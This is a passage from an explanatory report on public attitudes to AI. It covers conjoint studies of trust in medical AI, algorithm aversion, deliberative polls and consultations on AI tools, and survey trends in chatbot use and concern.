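Later studies of patients have often given explanation more weight than the juries did. Many of them are conjoint experiments, in which researchers infer from people's choices how much accuracy they would give up. The effect of a feature is:

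effect = share of options with the feature that people choose − share of options without it that people choose

In an invented example, people choose between pairs of cancer screening services. Each service is either 80% or 90% accurate, and a human checks the results of some. People choose 60% of the services with a human check and 40% of those without one, so the check has an effect of 20 points. They choose 56% of the more accurate services and 44% of the less accurate ones, so ten points of accuracy have an effect of 12 points. Accuracy varies independently of the check, so differences in accuracy cannot explain the 20-point gap. The human check therefore affects people's choices more than ten points of accuracy do.

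If each point of accuracy counted equally, the check would be worth about 17 points of accuracy (10 × 20 / 12). But nobody in the example saw a service with 97% accuracy, so the 17-point figure is a guess. The results are also averages, and some people would reject any service without a human while others would not care.

*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 3,000 American adults around the end of 2024. Participants imagined having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. A machine would photograph it and make an initial diagnosis. They chose one visit from each of six pairs. The visits differed in how well the AI performed, whether a clinician was present, what data the AI had learned from, and who had approved it.

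| Feature of the visit | Effect on choice |
|---|---|
| Clinician present | +18.4 points |
| AI as good as a general practitioner, not worse | +19.1 points |
| AI as good as a specialist, not worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 points |
| AI better than a specialist, not worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 points |
| Approval by the federal regulator | +11.1 points |
| Certification by the local hospital | +7.8 points |

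Across the full range tested, performance mattered most, as Bracic and colleagues conclude. But much of its effect came from participants avoiding an AI worse than a general practitioner. Improving an AI from a general practitioner's level to better than a specialist's added 13.4 points (32.5 − 19.1), less than having a clinician in the room did. Participants seem to have cared a great deal about whether the AI reached a doctor's standard, and somewhat less about how far it exceeded it.

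The same point helps to explain a Danish result that at first seems to contradict the American one. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, had 1,027 people choose between AI systems for their own diagnosis or treatment. The researchers calculated a score for each version of a feature, then expressed the features' importance as percentages:

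importance = gap between a feature's best and worst scores / sum of these gaps for all features

Responsibility for the decision accounted for 46.8% of the total importance, compared with 27.3% for explanation, 14.8% for testing for discrimination and 6.6% for performance. Making a physician responsible scored 1.90 and making the system responsible scored −1.90, a gap of 3.80. All six gaps add up to about 7.90, which would put responsibility at roughly 48%. The published figure is probably different because the software calculates importance for each person before averaging.

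Every system in the experiment was at least as good as a physician, so the result does not mean that Danes hardly care whether a diagnosis is right. Ploug and colleagues left out worse systems because they thought hospitals would not introduce them, and they say that including one would probably have changed how much weight people gave to performance. They also described the best system as "significantly better" than a physician, without saying how many mistakes it made.

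*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* reports a survey of dermatology patients in which explanation also had more influence than accuracy, though only by 26.6% to 20.6%. The gap was wider among patients who had used AI before (29.5% to 16.0%). About 42% said they would not rely on a system if neither they nor their clinician could trace how it reached a decision. Many of these patients may have been content for their clinician alone to understand the decision.

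### The use matters more than its stated risks

In August 2023 the UK government included a conjoint experiment in its tracker survey to compare different uses of AI. Each of the 4,225 online respondents chose the scenario they preferred from each of five pairs. Each scenario named a use, a benefit over other methods and a risk. Half of the respondents also saw a safeguard against the risk.

| Feature | Importance without safeguards | Importance with safeguards |
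|---|---|---|
| What the AI is for | 60.9% | 63.5% |
| Risk | 24.1% | 23.8% |
| Benefit | 14.9% | 12.7% |

People were most likely to choose scenarios in which AI detected cancer from an X-ray, followed by those in which it identified people who needed help with energy bills. They were less likely to choose scenarios in which it marked homework or assessed whether someone would repay a loan. Telling respondents that an AI could be faster or more accurate had little effect. They may have already assumed this about cancer detection, in which case naming the use implied part of the benefit. The use would also have mattered less if the government had compared only medical uses, which differ less from one another than cancer screening does from marking homework.

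The possible theft of personal information deterred people most, and promising to keep it secure reduced this effect. Safeguards weakened the effects of most other risks too. Warning that it would be hard to know who was responsible for a mistake made no difference, but adding the safeguard that a human was always responsible made people slightly more likely to choose the scenario. This agrees with the Danish finding on responsibility.

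Safeguards weakened most of the individual risks, but the overall importance of risk fell by only 0.3 points. If the government measured importance as the gap between the best and worst versions, as Ploug and colleagues did, the positive effect of human responsibility may have kept that gap wide.

People were slightly more likely to choose a scenario when its risk was that the AI's decisions would be difficult to understand. They probably didn't want such an AI, but the other scenario often carried a different risk, such as stolen data, that they may have thought was worse. In a separate question, 23% named decisions that humans can't understand or explain among the greatest risks of AI, and 45% named job losses.

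### Abandoning an algorithm after a mistake

Reading that a program is 95% accurate is different from watching it make a mistake. In their 2015 work on algorithm aversion, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey studied what happens after people see such mistakes. In some of their experiments, participants used details from applications to forecast how well business school students would do. A statistical model made the same forecasts more accurately. In a practice stage, some participants saw how the model's forecasts turned out and others did not. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's.

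Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who makes the same mistake. Participants who had watched the model work were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. This reaction can lead to more mistakes. If, hypothetically, a program makes 10 mistakes in 100 cases and a clerk makes 20, an office that replaces the program with the clerk after the program's first mistake will make twice as many from then on.

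In 2018 the same researchers reported a partial remedy. Participants were considerably more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, and their forecasts were better as a result. This worked even when they could move each forecast by only a couple of points, a limit that keeps people from making a good forecast much worse.

Letting people adjust a good program's output slightly is therefore a way to encourage them to use it with little loss of accuracy, at least when the output is a number. A yes-or-no decision, such as a diagnosis, is harder to adjust slightly. The experiments also gave control to the person using the model. If a bank lets its clerk adjust a credit score, the clerk may trust the program more, but the customer gains no control.

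Later research suggests that algorithm aversion is not a fixed dislike of machines. The experiments on algorithm appreciation found that people often prefer an algorithm's advice when they have not seen it make a mistake, and Zehnle and colleagues found little resistance to AI on average. Bracic and colleagues found that patients respond strongly to being told how well a medical AI performs. However, their participants never received a wrong diagnosis from the AI, so the experiment can't show whether seeing one mistake would undo the effect.

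Lack of explanation alone can make people reluctant to use a program. Nussberger and colleagues cite a study in which people who found a joke-recommending program opaque avoided its recommendations, even though they knew it chose better than humans did. An explanation might also help people forgive a mistake by revealing a sensible reason for it, though it could equally reveal an absurd one.

### Why the answers differ

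The findings conflict partly because the studies offered people different choices. The Ada Lovelace Institute included human decision-making as an answer, and 37% chose it. The juries compared three automated systems, so jurors could not vote for a doctor to decide. People also seem more willing to give up an explanation than human control. In Denmark, having a physician responsible mattered more than an explanation, and in the 2018 dialogue on patient data, participants wanted clinicians to have the final say even when an algorithm was more likely to be right.

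How accuracy is described also matters. The institute's question used the phrase "less accurate", which could mean one extra mistake in a thousand decisions, while the jurors knew that the fully explained system would make 20 extra mistakes in a hundred. Someone could reasonably accept the smaller loss and refuse the larger one, and so appear to favour explanation in the survey and accuracy on the jury.

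People care more about how AI reaches its decisions when the stakes are higher. BritainThinks, a research firm that worked for a UK government body, found that participants' views on transparency and accountability depended on how risky they thought a use was. But stakes alone cannot explain the juries' votes, because a missed stroke and a wrongful prosecution are both very serious. The votes seem to depend more on what people can do with the reason for a decision. An offender can use it to dispute a false statement in a police record, while someone having a stroke needs treatment before anything else.

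This may also explain why the Danish and dermatology patients wanted more explanation than the jurors did. A person with a skin condition usually has time to ask questions and choose between treatments. The explanation may also be more useful to the doctor than to the patient. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, though the physicians were not asked to give up accuracy for it.

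People may also choose differently for themselves than for a public service. The jurors voted on what the health service, a company or a police force should use, which encourages people to think about total mistakes. The Danes chose a system for their own care and may have imagined a conversation with their doctor. In the kidney case, 13 of the 36 jurors thought it at least fairly important for an individual to receive an explanation, yet 33 voted for the system that gave almost none. None of these studies randomly assigned people to choose for themselves or for everyone, so the size of this effect is unknown.

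Van der Veer and colleagues suggest that developers could avoid some of these choices by running a simple model alongside a complex one and showing users both results. This would give a doctor reasons to discuss with the patient, but those reasons would come from the simple model, and the complex one might have reached the same answer differently. Data scientists who discussed the juries' findings warned against misrepresenting how a system decided just to satisfy the person asking. Such an explanation might reassure a patient but would not help them challenge a mistake.

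## Does discussion or experience change people's minds?

Discussion changes some people's opinions of automation, but not always toward the acceptance its promoters often expect from people who know more about it. It can make people more opposed to a machine acting by itself even as they grow more positive about AI in general. It is harder to tell whether using AI makes people like it, as promoters also often expect, because people who already like it are more likely to use it.

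### Before and after a discussion

To measure whether people change their minds, organisers have to ask them the same question twice. A deliberative poll does this with a few hundred people, who answer a survey, study briefing materials, discuss proposals in small groups, question a panel of experts and then answer the survey again. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several such polls on AI with Meta, which owns Facebook. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) gives the share of people in each of ten national samples who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives.

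| Year | Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| 2023 | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| 2023 | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| 2023 | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% |
| 2024 | India | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| 2024 | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| 2025 | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% |

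The share rose in all ten samples, by 1 to 12 points. But the Americans who took part in 2025 were less positive after their discussion than the 2023 participants were before theirs, so whatever made American opinion more negative in those two years had a larger effect than the discussion did.

The 319 Americans in the 2025 poll discussed glasses with built-in AI. Over the event, opposition to glasses that decide automatically when to record rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. Support hardly changed (18.2% to 16.0%), while the share with no opinion or a middle position fell from 27.1% to 11.3%, so many people without a firm view apparently came to oppose the idea. Support for glasses that record only when the wearer tells them to rose from 72.5% to 85.5%. Participants also became more positive about AI's effect on their lives, so a more favorable view of AI does not necessarily mean greater acceptance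 of automation.

Participants had also become better informed, but only in some respects. In a multiple-choice quiz, the share who could define a language model's "hallucinations" (false statements it presents as fact) rose from 38.4% to 55.0%. The share who knew what kind of data such models use rose only from 12.0% to 13.4%.

### What happens without a discussion

Opinions can change between two surveys for reasons unrelated to the discussion. People may see a news story, or the first questionnaire may start them thinking. Organisers can allow for this with a control group, which answers both surveys but discusses nothing:

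effect of discussion = (participants after − participants before) − (control group after − control group before)

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,545 participants in the 2023 poll, from four countries, with 1,108 people in control groups. One proposal was to make chatbots as humanlike as possible even if users did not know they were talking to a machine. German participants' average rating of it fell by about 0.69 points, but the control group's fell by 0.50. Discussion therefore accounts for only about 0.19 points of the drop, and that difference could be chance.

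The researchers made this comparison for 36 proposals in each country, or 144 comparisons in all. Discussion had a statistically significant effect in 30 of them: 11 in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about seven significant results. Discussion therefore changed some opinions, but the researchers detected no effect in about four-fifths of the comparisons. They may have missed small effects, since each national group had only a few hundred people.

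Some of the clearest effects concerned control over personal data. American and Brazilian participants turned against chatbots that use someone's past conversations without telling them, but became more favourable toward the practice when the user knew about it and could read and delete the history.

The published comparison with the control groups covers these 36 proposals but not the question of whether AI has a positive impact. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) nevertheless lists the rise in positive views first among its key findings. The rise may well be real, since it appeared in every country, but these figures don't show how much of it came from the discussion. It is also impossible to tell how much the discussion contributed to the growing opposition to automatic recording in 2025, because the lab's report on that poll compares participants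 with the control group only before the event.

Between the two surveys, the share of participants in the United States who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 59.5% to 71.3%. Trying a chatbot for the first time may have improved these new users' opinion of AI more than discussing it did.

The results also don't show how everyone would react to a discussion. YouGov interviewed 4,082 Americans for the 2023 poll, of whom 1,357 were interested in taking part and 393 did. The control group also came from those who were interested, so it is a fair comparison for the participants, but neither group represents people unwilling to spend a weekend talking about chatbots.

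### The consultation by Nesta and Beam

A British consultation in late 2025 produced two figures that appear to show a large change of mind about Magic Notes, a program that Beam developed for social workers. The program records and transcribes a meeting, then drafts a summary, which the social worker must check and correct. TechRound reported that satisfaction was 13% before the discussion, that 74% felt afterwards that the program's benefits outweighed its risks, and that support had risen. Nesta, the research foundation that ran the consultation, also paired the two figures in its publicity as evidence that such workshops can overcome unease about AI.

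The two figures measure different things. Nesta's full report, *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?*, found that 13% were satisfied with the existing social care process, which doesn't measure their view of Magic Notes. Someone whose mother had waited months for a care assessment could have arrived dissatisfied with social care and already in favour of anything that saved social workers time. The report gives no earlier figure for whether participants thought the program's benefits outweighed its risks, and few could have had an opinion on a program they had probably never heard of.

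The report's figures on risk have a similar problem. Participants first rated their concern about AI tools in general, then rated the same risks for Magic Notes after hearing what Beam was doing about them. Concern was lower the second time, but participants were then rating a note-taking program with a human check rather than all AI, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind.

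Nesta asked participants one question about attitudes to AI both before and after their session. The share who trusted public sector organisations to use AI responsibly rose from 46% to 58%, a net gain of about 16 of the 136 people who answered. The report describes no control group, and participants answered the second time at the end of a session that almost all of them had enjoyed, so some of the increase may have been goodwill that would fade within weeks.

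The workshops do not seem to produce approval automatically. Earlier in 2025 the foundation had used the same method to assess Consult, a government program that sorts the public's responses to consultations into themes. The results are in Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?*

| Participants' view | Magic Notes | Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the existing process | 13% | 27% |
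| Positive about using the program | 83% | 60% |
| Comfortable with the level of risk | 72% | 42% |
| Benefits outweigh risks | 74% | 45% |

About 100 people rated Magic Notes and 144 rated Consult, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 29-point gap in the last row. After hearing the developers' plans, more than three-quarters of the Consult group still worried that someone could manipulate the program with misleading data. Evidently, people can spend hours learning about an AI tool and remain unconvinced.

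### How organisers can steer the result

Participants in a dialogue usually start out knowing little about the subject, so they depend on what the organisers tell them. In 2016 the facilitators' medical example showed the technology succeeding, and their image-recognition example showed it failing. In the 2019 juries, the witnesses on health were closer to the patients' point of view than the witnesses on recruitment were to the job applicants'.

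For Magic Notes, most of the evidence came from Beam's own technical tests and from surveys and interviews in councils that had tried the program. Beam also reviewed the scripts of the videos that participants watched. A key factor in participants' judgement was the trial finding that 93% of social workers valued the program and wanted to keep it. Participants heard much less about the people whose meetings it had recorded, and some asked why nobody had involved those people in testing it. A company can influence a discussion with accurate evidence about its own product if it studied the users most likely to benefit.

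A sponsor can also influence what people discuss. Democracy Technologies, a website about digital participation, describes the 2023 poll as the first that a private company initiated to collect opinions relevant to its own products. In the 2025 poll, the proposals about glasses dealt with when the glasses should record and who should set the rules. Participants could support strict rules, but they could not vote for a proposal that companies should not sell the glasses at all.

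Taking part in a dialogue may itself raise support for a policy. In the online dialogues in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), participants said whether they supported a policy for AI assistants, rated each of its clauses, and then said again whether they supported it. Support rose every time. The researchers treat this as basic evidence of deliberation, and reading the details may have answered some people's doubts. But people may also like a policy more just because they have spent time on it, and the dialogues had no comparison that could rule this out.

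Organisers guard against these problems in several ways. Stanford's polls use briefing materials that outsiders have checked and panels of experts who disagree. For a 2025 poll with six companies, the outsiders included the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. For Magic Notes, an independent expert assessed the program, and the organisers registered their methods publicly, which makes it harder to select only flattering results afterwards. Outside researchers can also reanalyse the answers, and Meta supports a group that does this with data from its polls.

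Participants can report pressure if they notice it. In the 2025 American poll, 20% agreed that the discussion platform had sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. The platform's software manages speaking turns and prompts quiet people to join in, so some participants may have mistaken a prompt for persuasion. People are more likely to notice pressure from a moderator than the absence of a speaker with relevant evidence.

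None of these defences shows how much a different set of examples would have changed the result. Organisers could find out by giving randomly chosen groups different examples or witnesses, as survey researchers do with question wordings. The Magic Notes workshops came close to this, because only half of the sessions included questions to an expert. Comparing the two halves could show whether meeting an expert made people more favourable.

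### Conditions that a survey would miss

Workshop participants explained what their support for Magic Notes depended on, whereas a survey might have found only that most people supported it. Participants wanted social workers to ask permission every time and to have another way of working when someone refused. Many doubted that young children or very frail people could give meaningful consent, and some did not want the program used in meetings with victims of abuse.

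They also questioned the human check that made the program seem safe. One participant asked whether social workers overworked enough to need the program would have time to read its summaries properly, so groups suggested that managers do random spot checks. Another participant, thinking as a manager about the hours the program would save, admitted, "I would give them an extra 5 cases". Adding cases in this way is a weakness in the case for the program, because the promised benefit to families depends on social workers spending the saved time with them.

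Of the 137 participants, 36 were receiving social care. Their answers to the polls did not differ significantly from everyone else's, though with so few people only a large difference would have been significant. But in discussion they were more likely to mention mistakes in the notes that social workers already write by hand, and they wanted to check the program's summaries themselves, neither of which would have shown up in a poll that recorded only approval.

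The 2025 poll with six companies also found that people's answers depended on safeguards. Its 503 participants in India and the United States discussed AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), participants were wary of using agents for complex medical or financial tasks, but more open to such uses if the user had to give final approval.

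Dialogues and surveys work best together. Few pollsters would think to ask about the extra five cases, but once a dialogue participant raises the point, a survey of thousands can measure how many people share the worry. Organisers also need to hold the dialogue early enough for the answers to matter. More than 100 councils were already trying Magic Notes when the workshops took place, and several groups said the public should have been consulted earlier.

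### More users, but no less concern

Concern about AI has not fallen in the United States as chatbot use has grown, though it should have if people came to like AI by using it. In surveys by Pew Research Center, the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, and 24% now use them every day. The true increase may be larger, because the 2024 question counted anyone who had ever used a chatbot, including people who tried one once and gave up. Over about the same period, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI went from 51% to 52%.

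Dissatisfaction with chatbots does not seem to be the reason. In the 2026 survey, 30% of all adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. Since only 49% of adults use chatbots, that 30% is about six in ten users. People can find a chatbot useful at work and still worry that it will eliminate their jobs.

Yet people who use AI are much more positive about it than people who don't. Gilbert and Zandermann found that 26% of weekly users in the UK saw AI as a risk to society, compared with 56% of non-users. If use caused this whole difference, the spread of chatbots should have reduced concern by roughly:

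fall in concern = increase in share of users × difference between users and non-users = 0.16 × 30 points ≈ 5 points

The calculation is rough because it applies a British gap in perceived risk to an American question about feelings. Other events may have worried people enough to cancel out the fall. Still, the lack of a decline is a reason to doubt that use explains the whole gap.

Some of the gap probably existed before people started using AI. In the same British survey, 38% named a lack of trust in AI's content as a barrier to adopting it, making it the most commonly named barrier. When distrustful people avoid AI, the remaining users are more favourable on average, even if using it changes no one's opinion. The same difficulty arises with robotaxis, whose passengers are much calmer about them than other people.

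Changes in who uses AI can also make users seem to grow disillusioned. Suppose that in a village of 100 people, 30 use a chatbot and aren't worried about AI, while the other 70 don't use it and are worried. If 20 of the worried people start using it because their employers expect them to, 20 of the 50 users (40%) will be worried, although nobody has changed their mind. As AI spreads from enthusiasts to everyone else, surveys of users will tend to find more mixed feelings for this reason alone.

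Experiments can separate the effect of using AI from differences between people who use it and people who don't, by assigning experiences at random. In the experiments on emotional support, a short conversation with an AI made people more willing to choose one again. But being willing to use AI oneself is different from approving of its effects on society. In another experiment, people did tasks for either a human boss or an algorithm that hired them and assigned their work. Having an algorithm as a boss affected the quality of their work and their willingness to do it, but the researchers found no evidence that it changed their support for AI in public policy.

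Because most experiments are short, it would also be useful to follow the same people over several years. Pew draws its respondents from a standing panel, so it may be possible to compare members who started using chatbots between two surveys with members who did not. This would show whether the new users' opinions changed after they started, but something else, such as a new job, could have changed both their habits and their views.

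### Using AI less on purpose

King's College London found that 42% of UK adults deliberately limit their use of AI, including some who are positive about it. The most common reasons were privacy and security (29%) and a preference for continuing to work as they do now (22%). Lack of skill was not the main obstacle. Gen Z limit their use more than older generations do, yet the survey's full report, *AI*, by Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, found that they were overwhelmingly confident in their ability to use AI.

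The researchers found that even the people who use AI most are ambivalent about it. Kate Devlin, who worked on the survey, says many people hold both favourable and unfavourable opinions of it. Limiting one's use is a reasonable response to mixed feelings. For example, someone might let a chatbot plan a holiday but not show it their medical records.

Such choices may be getting harder to make. In the same survey, 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. Rising use is therefore a poor sign of approval, since some of it comes from companies adding AI to products people already had. In the United States, more people read the AI summaries at the top of search results (60%) than use chatbots (49%), and people can read a summary without choosing to use AI.
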